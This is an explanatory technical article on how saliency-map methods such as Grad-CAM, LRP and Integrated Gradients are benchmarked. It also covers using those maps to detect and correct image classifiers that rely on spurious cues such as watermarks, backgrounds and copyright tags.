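In ResNet-50, one cell of Grad-CAM's 7 by 7 grid covers 32 by 32 pixels, or 1,024 in total. Grad-CAM's score on the "top 1,000" measure therefore depends mostly on whether its strongest area lies on the object. The 1,000 highest pixels of an Integrated Gradients map can be scattered over the whole image, and each one that misses the object lowers the score.

The pointing game favors some coarse maps even more. KernelSHAP, which belongs to neither family, divides the photograph into about 80 regions and estimates the importance of each by covering many combinations of them. All the pixels in a region get the same value, so several hundred pixels tie for the highest value. The software used in *Playing the Network Backward* counts a hit if any of these pixels lies on the object. If the top region has 600 pixels and only 60 are on the zebra, the map gets full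 credit, although a pixel chosen at random from the region would hit the zebra only 10% of the time.

KernelSHAP had the best pointing score on ViT-B/16, at 96.1%, but it lost this lead when the researchers picked one pixel at random from those tied for the highest score. The γ-rule then became the best of the established methods. Rankings by pointing score can therefore depend on how the software handles ties.

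Coarseness has the opposite effect when a test removes single pixels. In the table, Grad-CAM has the worst ablation score on both convolutional networks, behind even the plain gradient. The researchers also ran an ablation test that removes squares of 39 by 39 pixels until none are left. In that test, Grad-CAM did better than the plain gradient on both VGG-16 and ResNet-50. On ResNet-50, its average logit was 4.34, compared with 5.03 for the plain gradient (lower is better). The two tests also differ in how much of the image they remove, so the size of the pieces may not be the only cause of the reversal.

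The γ-rule did best of the established methods on all three networks in the test with squares. This is better evidence for LRP than a lead in only one kind of ablation would be, at least for photographs with one main object.

Grad-CAM's maps also change less when random noise is added to the input. On ResNet-50, the largest relative change was 0.29 for Grad-CAM, 0.63 for the γ-rule and 1.45 for the plain gradient. This is partly because Grad-CAM's maps have only 49 cells, too few to show small changes in position.

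### Why object outlines can penalize a faithful map

Tests that compare saliency maps with boxes or outlines around objects assume that the classifier relies on the object. Rao and colleagues argue that networks also use the surroundings. If 4 units of a classifier's boat score come from the boat and 6 from the water, a faithful map puts only 40% of its attribution on the boat. A method that ignored the classifier and traced the boat's edges could get 100% on the test.

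A box around a boat includes some water, so a saliency map scored against the box gets credit for marking water near the hull. Scoring against an exact outline of the boat removes that credit, which is correct if the classifier uses only the hull. But if the classifier uses the water, the outline penalizes a faithful map more heavily than the box would.

In tests by Kohlbrenner and colleagues, covering the object lowered the logit more than covering the rest of the image. This suggests that, for most ImageNet photographs, it is reasonable to assume the classifier relies mainly on the object. The assumption is least reliable for classifiers that rely on spurious features, which are the ones that matter most to someone looking for such features.

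*Playing the Network Backward* shows that better location can come with worse ablation scores. With its default settings on ViT-B/16, the αβ-rule placed 50.9% of its attribution inside the object's outline. The researchers then tried 672 settings of a modified version that concentrates relevance on the strongest paths. The best setting for location reached 71.1%, more than any established method. However, the average logit during ablation rose from 6.97 to 7.48, so the map was worse at finding the pixels the score depended on. The researchers note that a sharper map can leave out evidence outside the object that the network uses.

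Grids avoid part of the problem because the background belongs to the same photograph as the object, so water around the boat counts as correct whether or not the network uses it. Similar backgrounds in two photographs are still a problem. If a zebra and an elephant both stand on grass, the grass in the elephant's photograph may raise the zebra logit, and a faithful map would lose points for marking it. DiFull prevents this, but it cannot show whether a map correctly divides relevance between the zebra and the grass beneath it.

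A tester could also train a classifier on artificial pictures in which every class appears equally often on every background. The background alone would then not predict the label, so attribution to it would be more likely to be an error. The attribution could still be correct, since the classifier might use the background as a suppressor, for example to correct for dim light on the object. Such a test would also reveal little about photographs in which boats usually appear with water.

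For a convolutional network, Grad-CAM at the last layer is enough if the user only needs to know which large object a score depends on and the image contains no second object of the same class. LRP with the γ-rule is better for finer detail. On a vision transformer, LRP with the γ-rule or AttnLRP is preferable to the gradient-based methods tested. The final table lists these results with the main caveat for each.

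| Method | Test | Network | Score | Caveat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP, ε-rule and αβ-rule | Region perturbation on three collections | ImageNet and MIT Places classifiers | Best of three methods | The gradients had no sign, and developers of LRP ran the test |
| Plain gradient | Region perturbation on SUN397 | MIT Places classifier | Worse than random order | The network had learned from a different collection |
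| Integrated Gradients, at the pixels | Grid pointing game | VGG19, ResNet-152 | Near chance (25%) | Speckle can hide a correct total |
| Integrated Gradients, at the last convolutional layer | Grid pointing game | VGG19, ResNet-152 | About equal to Grad-CAM | In a ResNet, the two calculations are nearly the same |
| LRP, z+ rule in the convolutional layers | Grid pointing game | VGG19, ResNet-152 | High at every layer | Any pixel in the right photograph counts |
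| Grad-CAM | DiFull | VGG19, ResNet-152 | Lower than in the grid pointing game | Errors come from a second object of the same class |
| Guided Backpropagation | DiFull | VGG19, ResNet-152 | Near 100% | Its maps hardly change with the class |
| Grad-CAM | Top 1,000 pixels on ImageNet-S | ResNet-50 | 85.0% | One cell of the map covers 1,024 pixels |
| LRP, γ-rule | Share inside the outline on ImageNet-S | ResNet-50 | 71.1% | Evidence in the background counts as an error |
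| AttnLRP | Logit during ablation on ImageNet-S | ViT-B/16 | 6.43 (plain gradient: 8.08) | The ranking ignores whether relevance is positive or negative |
| KernelSHAP | Pointing game on ImageNet-S | ViT-B/16 | 96.1% | One tied pixel on the object is enough for a hit |

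## Finding backgrounds and watermarks that a classifier relies on

Most networks in these benchmarks rely mainly on the object, so a good score is only indirect evidence that a map can expose a fault nobody is looking for. More direct evidence comes from PASCAL VOC 2007, where the Fisher vector classifier that Bach and colleagues studied seemed to recognize boats by the water and horses by a copyright tag. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) examined this classifier in much more detail. The title refers to a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching his trainer's reactions.

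### The tag on the horse pictures

On horses, the Fisher vector classifier had an average precision of 80.5%, close to the deep network's 81.6%, but their LRP maps differed. The deep network's maps placed the relevance on the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector maps concentrated it on a small copyright tag in the lower left corner. About a fifth of the horse pictures, all from one online collection of horse photographs, had such a tag. Because the tags were in both the training and test pictures, a classifier that learned to spot them also did better on the test, so the scores did not reveal the fault. Researchers had used the dataset as a benchmark for years, apparently without noticing the problem.

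Lapuschkin and colleagues confirmed that the Fisher vector classifier relied on the tag by editing pictures. When they removed the tag from a horse picture, the classifier no longer recognized the horse. The relevance in the corner disappeared and the rest of the map stayed the same. The deep network's prediction and map hardly changed. They also pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car in a meadow, and the Fisher vector classifier then labelled the picture a horse.

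Inserting the tag gives stronger evidence that the classifier relies on it than removing it does. Any edit can damage a picture and lower the score, but damage is unlikely to make the classifier label a car "horse". The meadow may have helped, since horses often stand on grass, but the classifier did not label the same picture "horse" without the tag.

These edits covered only a few pictures. Across the test set, the Fisher vector classifier found a considerably larger share of the tagged horses than of the untagged, while the deep network found similar shares of both. Researchers have since disputed whether LRP marks such a tag because the classifier uses it or because it stands out, but either way the edits are evidence that the classifier relies on the tag.

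### Boats without water

Lapuschkin and colleagues also tested both classifiers on a picture of a shipwreck on land. The Fisher vector classifier labelled it "aeroplane", and its map for "boat" showed strong evidence against a boat. The deep network's map still had positive relevance along the outline of the wreck. This is only one picture, but it fits the earlier prediction that the Fisher vector classifier would do badly on boats out of the water.

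In the Fisher vector maps of pictures taken on the water, boats below the horizon and people often had negative relevance because they hid the water. In the deep network's maps, people on deck often counted as evidence for a boat. People appear in almost a third of the boat pictures, so the deep network had probably learned a spurious feature too.

### Relevance outside and inside the box

To compare classes, Bach and colleagues introduced the outside-to-inside relevance ratio:

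μ = average relevance per pixel outside the object's box / average relevance per pixel inside it

A high ratio means that the classifier relies heavily on the surroundings. The ratio uses averages because the background usually has many more pixels than the object. Bounding boxes make the ratio imprecise because they can include background. For example, the box around an aeroplane climbing at an angle contains a lot of sky, and relevance on that sky counts as relevance on the aeroplane.

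Lapuschkin and colleagues changed the definition to include only pixels with positive relevance, which can make a large difference for small marks. For example, suppose a picture has 100 pixels, 40 of them inside the box. Twenty of those 40 have a relevance of 1, three pixels of a tag outside the box have a relevance of 4, and all the others have zero. Under the original definition, the outside average is 12/60 = 0.2 and the inside average is 20/40 = 0.5, so the ratio is 0.4. Under the later definition, the averages are 4 and 1, so the ratio is 4. The original definition averages the tag's relevance over the whole background, most of which has none. The later one leaves out the pixels with zero relevance, so its ratio doesn't reflect how little of the background matters. Ratios from the two papers are not comparable.

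For most classes, the later ratio was much higher for the Fisher vector classifier than for the deep network, especially for boats and aeroplanes. The deep network had fairly high ratios for chairs, dining tables and sofas, which often appear together. A high ratio could therefore mean that a classifier uses other furniture, and only the maps can show whether it does.

Lapuschkin and colleagues suggest two reasons for the difference between the classifiers. The Fisher vector classifier computes separate statistics for eight overlapping areas of the picture, which makes it easy to learn a cue that always appears at the bottom or in one corner. It also trained only on the small VOC dataset, whereas the deep network had already trained on ImageNet, which has classes such as "zebra" and "sorrel" (a type of horse).

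### Spectral relevance analysis

Because nobody can inspect thousands of maps carefully, Lapuschkin and colleagues developed spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which groups the maps of a class so that a person needs to look at only a few from each group.

1. Compute an LRP map for every picture of the class.
2. Shrink the maps to the same small size. Lapuschkin and colleagues divided each map into a grid of 20 by 20 cells and added up the relevance in each cell. Grids from 5 by 5 to 50 by 50 gave similar results.
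3. Link each map to the few maps most similar to it. For n maps, they used log(n) neighbors.
4. Estimate the number of clusters from the eigenvalues of a matrix that describes these links.
5. Assign the maps to clusters, and inspect the maps and photographs in each one.

The matrix in step 4 is the graph Laplacian, L = D − W. W has a 1 for every linked pair of maps and a 0 elsewhere, and D has each map's number of links on its diagonal. The number of zero eigenvalues equals the number of completely separate groups. For example, if we have four maps and link only the first to the second and the third to the fourth, the eigenvalues are 0, 0, 2 and 2, so there are two groups. Real groups are rarely completely separate. If a weak link of weight 0.1 joins the second and third maps, the eigenvalues become about 0, 0.1, 2 and 2.1. The jump after the second value still suggests two clusters. Lapuschkin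 and colleagues used a normalized version of this matrix, which allows comparisons between classes of different sizes.

The analysis grouped the Fisher vector classifier's horse maps into four clusters. The relevance was on the horse and rider in one cluster, and on hurdles and other parts of a riding tournament in another. The remaining two contained pictures with the copyright tag, one in portrait format and one in landscape.

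SpRAy also revealed a fault in the deep network that the researchers had missed when they inspected its maps for all 20 classes. The network accepts only square pictures, so the software had padded the others by repeating their border pixels. For aeroplanes, this padding was usually plain blue, and the network had learned to use it. Changing the padding method strongly affected the network's output. This check mattered because the maps came from the αβ-rule with α = 2 in every layer, which gives similar maps for different classes.

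### Why many maps are better evidence than one

A highlight in the corner of a single map could be noise. If noise put a map's highest point in the lower left ninth of the picture one time in nine, five maps would all peak there about once in 59,000 tries. The user can also see what the pictures in a cluster have in common. One horse photograph might have a fence, a shadow and a tag near the same corner, but only the tag appears in every picture in the cluster.

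A saliency method could repeat the same error across many images. For example, a method that always highlights lettering would mark every tag, whether or not the classifier used it. Lapuschkin and colleagues have some evidence against this explanation. They applied the same clustering to the photographs themselves and to the deep network's maps, and neither produced a separate cluster for the tag. The comparison is imperfect because they used different LRP rules for the two classifiers.

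The maps can also help when accuracy is misleading. The deep network's success at finding horses seemed to depend on whether the picture contained a hurdle, but its maps marked the horse and rider, not the hurdle. Horses jumping hurdles are often photographed from the front, so the pose may explain the difference. Removing the hurdles from the pictures would have tested more directly whether the network relied on them.

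### Cues with no fixed place or shape

SpRAy compares shrunken maps cell by cell, so it works best when a cue is always in the same place. If one map marks only a logo at the lower left, and another marks only the same logo at the upper right, the two maps have no marked cells in common. They are as different from each other as either is from a map that marks a horse in the center. This probably explains why the copyright tag formed two clusters, since shrinking portrait and landscape pictures to the same square distorts them differently.

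A color cast over the whole picture is hard to detect by clustering the maps because it has no particular shape. A cue that appears in every picture of a class, such as water around boats, is also hard to detect this way because all the maps may fall into one cluster. An average of all the boat maps shows the water more easily.

One remedy is to cluster the relevance of an inner layer's filters instead of the relevance of pixels. A filter can respond to the same logo or color wherever it appears, and the user can average each filter's relevance over all positions. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* took this approach but found that the best layer varied between datasets. An early layer worked best for background brightness and a late layer for most other cues.

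### How much ImageNet classifiers depend on backgrounds

A saliency map can suggest that a classifier uses the background, but measuring how much the classifier depends on it requires changing the background. In *Noise or Signal* (2020), Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues did this by cutting out objects and pasting them onto backgrounds from other pictures. They used ImageNet-9, a set of ImageNet pictures in nine broad classes such as "dog", "insect" and "vehicle". The table gives the accuracy of two ResNet-50 networks. Guessing would score 11%.

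| Test pictures | Trained on all of ImageNet | Trained on the nine classes |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures | 96.2% | 96.3% |
| Object on a background from its own class | 82.3% | 89.9% |
| Object on a background from a random class | 76.3% | 75.6% |
| Background only | 17.8% | 43.6% |

Xiao and colleagues measured reliance on the background as the drop in accuracy from the second row to the third, since cutting and pasting damages the pictures in both. The drop is 6.0 percentage points for the network trained on all of ImageNet and 14.3 for the one trained on the nine classes. Across all the networks they tested, it was 6 to 14 points with training on ImageNet and 13 to 22 with training on the nine classes. They could not explain why training on all of ImageNet reduced the reliance. For the network trained on all of ImageNet, accuracy fell by 13.9 points from the first row to the second,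 more than twice the effect of changing the background's class, so comparing original pictures directly with those on random backgrounds would greatly overstate the reliance.

For 87.5% of the objects, they also found at least one background that made a classifier choose the background's class. This is a worst case, because they searched many backgrounds for each object. They estimated that about 35% of the pictures needed their background for a correct classification. To get this figure, they counted the pictures that classifiers trained on the smaller version of ImageNet-9 got right in the original but wrong with a random background. Some of these errors probably came from the cutting and pasting.

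A random background can lower accuracy by removing helpful evidence or by adding misleading evidence. *How Far Is Too Far?* (2026) reports that recognition declines steadily with semantic distance, and it includes controls that help separate these two effects. In the controls, the objects appear on plain black, plain white or random noise with a mix of coarse and fine detail similar to that of natural photographs. Using several neutral backgrounds is sensible because a classifier might treat black, for example, as evidence of a night scene.

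### Correcting the classifier

Once an audit has found a spurious feature, the simplest repair is to remove it from the training data and retrain. Xiao and colleagues trained a network on pictures of objects with random backgrounds. It was 17.3 percentage points more accurate than a network trained on the original pictures when both were tested on random backgrounds, but it did worse on the original pictures. Its saliency maps also highlighted more of the object in two example pictures.

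Other methods start from the trained classifier. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, by Delzer and Bender, compares five of them. Four need group labels, which record each picture's class and whether it contains the spurious feature.

- **Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR)** retrains only the last layer, on a small set with equally many pictures from each group.
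- **Group DRO** retrains the whole network and gives more weight to groups with large errors.
- **P-ClArC** removes the spurious feature's direction from the activations of an inner layer.
- **RR-ClArC** retrains the network with a penalty on how much its output changes along that direction.
- **Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD)** generates altered pictures that change the classifier's answer, and asks a person or another model whether the true class has changed. If not, it adds the altered picture to the training data with its original label.

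To find the direction for P-ClArC, we can subtract the average activations of untagged horse pictures from those of tagged ones. Using only horses keeps the difference between horses and other classes out of the direction. If v is this direction, scaled to length 1, and z is the average for untagged pictures, P-ClArC replaces the activations a with

a − v × (v · (a − z))

Suppose a layer has one feature for horses and one for tags, and z = (2, 0). With the correct direction, v = (0, 1), a tagged car with activations (0, 5) becomes (0, 0), so the tag has no effect. With a poorly estimated direction, v = (0.6, 0.8), an untagged car with activations (0, 0) becomes (0.72, 0.96), which adds evidence for both a horse and a tag. P-ClArC changes every picture this way, so a small error in the direction can harm pictures that have no tag.

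### The 2026 comparison

Delzer and Bender deliberately made the task hard. Most of their datasets had 800 training and 200 validation pictures. In the symmetric versions, the spurious feature matched the class in 98% of the pictures, leaving eight training and two validation pictures in each rare group. In the asymmetric versions, only one class had a rare group. They trained a ResNet-18 on each dataset and then tried to correct the network.

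The table gives accuracy averaged over the four groups, using the true group labels. In a symmetric dataset, a classifier that uses only the spurious feature would score 50%. In the watermark rows, the task is to recognize smiling faces, which usually have a bold watermark in the symmetric version and a faint one in the asymmetric version.

| Spurious feature | Uncorrected | DFR | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
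|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark on faces, symmetric | 51.3% | 57.5% | 56.3% | 65.9% | 68.7% | 79.6% |
| Watermark on faces, asymmetric | 59.4% | 58.2% | 64.0% | 65.6% | 80.5% | 86.6% |
| Gender, when classifying hair as blond, symmetric | 72.7% | 73.1% | 73.0% | 74.4% | 74.5% | 79.1% |
| Color cast in tissue images, asymmetric | 75.4% | 81.8% | 81.0% | 81.5% | 75.1% | 75.4% |
| Size of ovarian follicles | 72.5% | 82.7% | 79.2% | 76.6% | 79.8% | 83.9% |

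CFKD, which Bender also helped to develop, did best on six of the nine datasets in the full comparison, but it had advantages. In place of a human judge, it used a model trained on balanced data, which the other methods did not have. DFR normally uses pictures the classifier has not seen, but here it had to reuse training pictures, most of which the classifier already got right. Even after CFKD, the classifier was right on only 51.2% of the worst group in the symmetric watermark dataset.

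The group labels were a larger problem. Developers rarely have them, so Delzer and Bender also tried to obtain them with SpRAy. This worked reliably only for artificial pictures of squares, where the spurious feature was background brightness. In the symmetric watermark dataset, SpRAy put 42 pictures in the rare groups, including only 13 of the 20 that belonged there. With these labels, RR-ClArC's accuracy fell from 68.7% to 57.0%, while P-ClArC's fell only from 65.9% to 64.6%. On the follicles, RR-ClArC with SpRAy labels did worse than no correction.

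SpRAy gave no usable labels for gender because its clusters often followed the color of the background instead. The classifier may have used the background too, but there were no labels to check this against. Automatic clustering rarely gave good labels on any dataset, so Delzer and Bender usually had to outline the clusters by hand. They knew which feature they were looking for, but an auditor often would not.

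When a rare group has only two validation pictures, the classifier's accuracy on that group can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. Developers use this accuracy to choose settings, so they can easily pick a poor correction by chance. This explains why Group DRO did slightly better with SpRAy's labels than with the true labels on the symmetric watermark dataset. Collecting a few dozen more pictures without the spurious feature might help more than switching correction methods.

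### Which steps need LRP

None of the steps for neural networks strictly requires LRP. SpRAy can cluster maps from any attribution method, and an auditor could use Grad-CAM's coarse grids without shrinking them. The outside-to-inside ratio needs maps that separate positive from negative evidence, such as those from gradient times input or Integrated Gradients. The Fisher vector classifier is not a neural network, so Bach and colleagues had to design special LRP rules for it. Editing the pictures requires no map. The correction methods don't need one either once the group labels are known, and RR-ClArC computes its penalty from a gradient.

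The choice of saliency method can affect what an auditor finds. Lapuschkin and colleagues compared LRP with unsigned gradients on a network that played the video game Breakout. As the network learned to dig tunnels through the wall of bricks, LRP assigned more relevance to the tunnels, but the gradient maps never marked them. The gradients were strongest around the ball rather than on it, because they show where a change would affect the network's output.

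Speckle may matter less for clustering than for viewing. Summing the signed values within each cell cancels some of it. Delzer and Bender also found that maps that looked poor often gave good clusters on the squares, while clear maps of faces often did not. Good clusters depended more on maps resembling others in their group and differing from those in other groups. Delzer and Bender did not test gradient maps, so it is unclear how well SpRAy would work with gradient maps of photographs.

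## Whether maps respond to the confounder or to whatever stands out

LRP highlighted the copyright tag that the horse classifier relied on, but it might have highlighted the tag even if the classifier had ignored it, because lettering stands out from grass. Testing this requires several classifiers trained on the same photographs with the same mark, where the mark predicts the label in one classifier's training set but not in another's.

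### Confounders and suppressors

A classifier can have a reason to use a watermark in two different situations. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, define them by what causes what. Confounding occurs when an unobserved variable C affects both a feature X and the label Y:

X ← C → Y

The confounder C could be a photographer who takes mostly dog pictures and signs all of them. The signature (X) is then a spurious feature that predicts the label "dog" (Y), so P(Y | X) differs from P(Y).

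Suppression occurs when the label and an unrelated feature S both affect a third feature X:

S → X ← Y

The suppressor S carries no information about the label by itself, so P(Y | S) = P(Y). But X depends on both S and the label, so a classifier that also uses S can account for the part of X that comes from S and predict the label better than from X alone.

Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, give an example with two features:

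x₁ = z + η and x₂ = η

Suppose the dogs in a collection of pictures have paler fur than the cats, and let z be 1 for a dog and −1 for a cat. The lighting η varies from picture to picture and is unrelated to the animal. The brightness of the fur is x₁ = z + η and the brightness of the wall behind it is x₂ = η, both measured from an average level. A cat in bright light (η = 3) has a fur brightness of 2 and a dog in ordinary light (η = 0) has 1, so fur brightness alone is unreliable. Wall brightness alone is useless because it depends only on the lighting. But x₁ − x₂ = z, so a classifier with weights of 1 and −1 is always right, and the best classifier has to give the wall as much weight as the fur, with the opposite sign.

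The table shows what different methods assign to the two features for a dog. The score is 1 in both kinds of light.

| Method | Fur | Wall |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 1 | −1 |
| z-rule or gradient times input, bright light (η = 3) | 4 | −3 |
| z-rule or gradient times input, dim light (η = −3) | −2 | 3 |
| z+ rule, bright light | 1 | 0 |
| z+ rule, dim light | 0 | 1 |
| Covariance with the score over many pictures | 1 | 0 |

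In dim light, the z+ rule assigns the entire score for "dog" to the wall. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) cites an earlier proof that in a linear model, gradient-based methods, LRP and Deep Taylor Decomposition all reduce to the weights, in some cases multiplied by the input. They therefore all assign importance to suppressors. The method in the last row of the table avoids this by measuring how each feature varies with the classifier's output across a dataset. It works here because the output equals z, which is unrelated to the lighting.

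The suppressor's weight can differ from the informative feature's. In the general model that Wilming and colleagues analyze, the noise in the two features has standard deviations s₁ and s₂ and correlation c. The best weights satisfy w₂/w₁ = −c × s₁/s₂, so the suppressor gets no weight only if the noise is uncorrelated. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) uses a version in which the disturbance can affect the two features by different amounts. If the lighting changes the wall half as much as the fur, the wall needs twice the fur's weight, and a plain gradient map ranks it first. The paper also gives a medical example, in which the normal level of a disease marker differs between men and women, but the disease is equally common in both. A good classifier would use the patient's sex to correct the marker, even though sex does not predict the disease.

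A map that marks the wall may be right or wrong, depending on what the user wants to know. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) treats such attributions as errors, and Wilming and colleagues tentatively require an important feature to be statistically associated with the label. That requirement suits a search for shortcuts, since a classifier that stopped using the wall would get worse, but it is too strict for describing what a classifier uses. Suppose the label is whether two lamps are in the same state, and each is on half the time. Neither lamp alone is associated with the label, but the classifier needs both. A map that marks a suppressor correctly shows what the classifier uses, but it can mislead a user who assumes every marked feature predicts the label.

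Ablation tests do not help determine whether a map responds to the confounder or to whatever stands out. Wilming and colleagues show that removing the suppressor increases the classifier's error whenever the noise is correlated, so a map scores better on an ablation test if it marks the suppressor.

### One watermark and three training sets

Clark and colleagues used 4,800 photographs of cats and 4,800 of dogs to make three datasets. In the confounded dataset, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had a pale, translucent watermark with a logo and lettering near the top of the picture. In the balanced dataset, half of the dogs and half of the cats had the watermark. The third dataset had no watermarks. They trained a small convolutional network on each dataset, using five random initializations for each of five random splits of the data.

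The table gives the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which is the probability that the network ranks a random dog picture as more dog-like than a random cat picture. Guessing would score 0.5.

| Training data | Tested on confounded pictures | Tested on balanced pictures | Tested without watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded | 0.923 | 0.790 | 0.863 |
| Balanced | 0.887 | 0.886 | 0.892 |
| No watermarks | 0.847 | 0.871 | 0.898 |

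The AUROC of the network trained on confounded data fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark no longer predicted the class, so the network had clearly learned to use the watermark as a cue. It did better when no pictures had watermarks, probably because the watermark then could not make it rank a cat above a dog.

Next, Clark and colleagues made two copies of each test picture, one with the watermark and one without, and computed maps for both. They tested Integrated Gradients, DeconvNet, LRP's ε-rule, its αβ-rule with α = 2, and Gradient SHAP, a relative of Integrated Gradients that averages over random points between a baseline and the photograph. For comparison, they also used the photograph itself as a map, and the output of a Laplace filter, which detects edges without using any classifier. Their measure is

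relative importance = average importance per watermark pixel / average importance per pixel in the whole picture

The table gives the results for cat pictures with the watermark. Dog pictures scored slightly lower.

| Method | Confounded | Balanced | No watermarks in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeconvNet | 1.38 | 1.36 | 1.82 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.89 | 1.72 | 2.44 |
| Gradient SHAP | 1.87 | 1.70 | 2.38 |
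| LRP, ε-rule | 1.97 | 1.76 | 2.32 |
| LRP, αβ-rule | 2.11 | 1.77 | 3.18 |
| Laplace filter (no classifier) | 1.79 | 1.79 | 1.79 |
| Photograph itself (no classifier) | 1.40 | 1.40 | 1.40 |

Without the watermark, the same area scored between 0.99 and 1.24. Every method therefore gave the watermark extra importance, about twice the average in many cases, whether or not it predicted the class. The scores were highest for networks trained on images without watermarks. Putting the watermark in a random position instead of a fixed one gave similar results.

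Clark and colleagues also calculated how much of the variation in relative importance each factor explained. The presence of the watermark explained 45% of it for DeconvNet and up to 67% for the ε-rule. In a comparison of only the confounded and balanced networks, the training data explained 2% to 3%. They conclude that the maps respond mainly to structures that stand out in the test picture, and much less to what the network has learned.

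When Clark and colleagues looked for the main pattern of variation among the maps of watermarked pictures, the watermark was clearly visible in it for every method and every training set. This is a problem for methods that group maps, such as spectral relevance analysis. A cluster of maps that all highlight the same logo is weaker evidence of a shortcut than it seems, because a network trained on balanced data might produce one too.

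### How far the watermark result goes

Comparing 2% to 3% with 45% to 67% exaggerates the methods' failure. A perfect method might give the watermark a relative importance of 2 in the confounded network and 1 in the balanced one, and give the same area 1 in both networks when the watermark is absent. The four averages would then be 2, 1, 1 and 1. In an analysis of variance, the training data would account for only a third of the variation, and the presence of the watermark for another third. The training data's share is this low because training makes no difference in the pictures without the watermark. The 3% should therefore be compared with a maximum of about 33%. The real methods still fall far short, since a perfect method would have made the two factors equally important.

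The increase in relative importance when the watermark is added to a picture gives a more direct comparison. For the αβ-rule on cat pictures, this increase was 39% larger in the confounded networks than in the balanced ones (1.10 against 0.79). For the other four methods, it was 13% to 18% larger. The maps therefore contain some information about what the network learned, but a user with a single classifier has no balanced network to compare it with, and could not tell from a value of 1.9 which kind of training produced it.

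High importance for the watermark in the networks trained without watermarks may also be partly correct, because a faithful map should mark something that changes the score even if the network never learned it as a cue. The watermark did affect these networks' output: their AUROC fell from 0.90 to 0.87 on balanced pictures and to 0.85 on confounded ones. The larger drop on confounded pictures, where the watermark was mostly on dogs, suggests that it made pictures look slightly more like cats, since the AUROC would have risen if it had made them look more like dogs. However, results varied enough between training runs to leave this uncertain.

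This defense works less well for the balanced networks, whose AUROC stayed between 0.886 and 0.892 on all three kinds of test pictures. Their maps still gave the watermark 1.4 to 1.8 times the average importance. Clark and colleagues considered the possibility that these networks had learned to cancel the watermark, using the parts of it on the background as a suppressor to correct for the brightening of the animal. But suppression should have made the importance higher than in the networks trained without watermarks, and it was lower.

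A third limitation is that Clark and colleagues took the absolute value of every map, so they did not look at whether the evidence was for or against a class. Suppose four watermark pixels contribute 3, 2, 3 and 2 to the dog logit in the confounded network, and 3, −2, −3 and 2 in the balanced one. The average absolute importance is 2.5 in both, but the signed totals are 10 and 0, because the watermark supports "dog" only in the confounded network. That network's dog map should have positive relevance on the watermark and its cat map negative relevance. Subtracting the cat logit from the dog logit before making the map should show the difference more clearly, but they did not test this. Their result applies fully to the unsigned maps that many users look at, but not necessarily to signed or contrastive ones.

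The study also tested only small convolutional networks, with each method at its default settings. Its watermark covered about 12% of the picture. The horse tag was much smaller and hardly affected the LRP maps of the deep network that didn't use it, so LRP doesn't mark lettering in every network.

### Inverted colors and lightness

A watermark can stand out because it is bright or because it has sharp edges. To separate the two, Clark and colleagues inverted the color encoding, so that 0 stood for the brightest value and 1 for the darkest. The pictures contained the same information, and networks trained on them were about as accurate as before.

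With inverted storage, Gradient SHAP and the ε-rule gave the watermarked area less importance than the same area without the watermark. Integrated Gradients did the same for the confounded and balanced networks, but showed no visible change for the networks trained without watermarks. These results follow from how the methods treat values near zero. A baseline of zero is black under the usual storage and white under the inverted one, so inversion moves a pale watermark from far above the baseline to close to it. The ε-rule behaves much like gradient times input, which also gives little importance to values near zero. For these methods, a feature stands out largely because its stored values are high, so a user could make the same watermark fade from the map by changing the file format.

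DeconvNet and the αβ-rule still gave the watermark more importance. DeconvNet never multiplies by the pixel values. The αβ-rule does use them, but it tends to follow the strongest activations, and edges can activate filters strongly whichever way the pixel values are stored. This may explain why the αβ-rule's results differed from those of the ε-rule.

A second study changed the lightness of whole pictures. Clark and colleagues took 15,000 photographs of animals and 15,000 of vehicles from COCO and stored each pixel as hue, lightness and saturation. In the confounded data, they darkened half the animals and brightened half the vehicles. In the balanced data, they darkened a quarter of each class and brightened another quarter. The networks trained on the confounded data relied heavily on lightness, and their AUROC fell from 0.97 to 0.64 on balanced pictures.

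For every method except DeconvNet, brightening a picture increased the lightness channel's share of importance and darkening it reduced that share, regardless of the training data. Part of this effect is arithmetic. If a score includes 2 × lightness, raising the lightness from 0.3 to 0.6 doubles that term, whether or not lightness predicted the class in training. The gap in this share between dark and bright pictures was wider for the confounded networks, especially with the αβ-rule, so the maps again weakly reflected what the networks had learned.

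DeconvNet's lightness share changed as a user would want. It rose for both darkened and brightened pictures in the confounded networks and did not noticeably change in the other two. But DeconvNet failed to separate the training sets in the watermark study, so this result is a poor reason to choose it.

The background can also change the map when the object stays the same. Budding, Eitel and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating saliency methods on artificial data with different background types*, added the same artificial lesions to brain scans and to smooth random noise, and trained a network on each type of image to recognize images with lesions. Guided Backpropagation and DeconvNet mostly reproduced the background. The plain gradient and the z-rule gave clearer maps on the scans, but they also marked lesions in scans that had none. This shows that a method's reliability on one kind of background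 may not carry over to another, although the study did not use natural photographs or test a spurious feature.

### Objects pasted into scenes

Clark and colleagues did not test Grad-CAM, which did well in a similar earlier experiment. In *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, Yang and Kim (2019) pasted ten kinds of objects from COCO into ten kinds of scenes, with 1,000 pictures of each combination. They trained one ResNet-50 to name the object and another to name the scene. Every object appeared equally often in every scene, so neither network could use the other's target as a cue. Removing the object lowered the object network's accuracy from 91.1% to 9.7%, which is chance level, and raised the scene network's from 94.0% to 95.5%.

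A good map should therefore give a pasted dog much more importance in the object network than in the scene network. Grad-CAM showed the largest difference of the saliency methods tested, which did not include LRP. Guided Backpropagation gave the dog similar importance in both networks.

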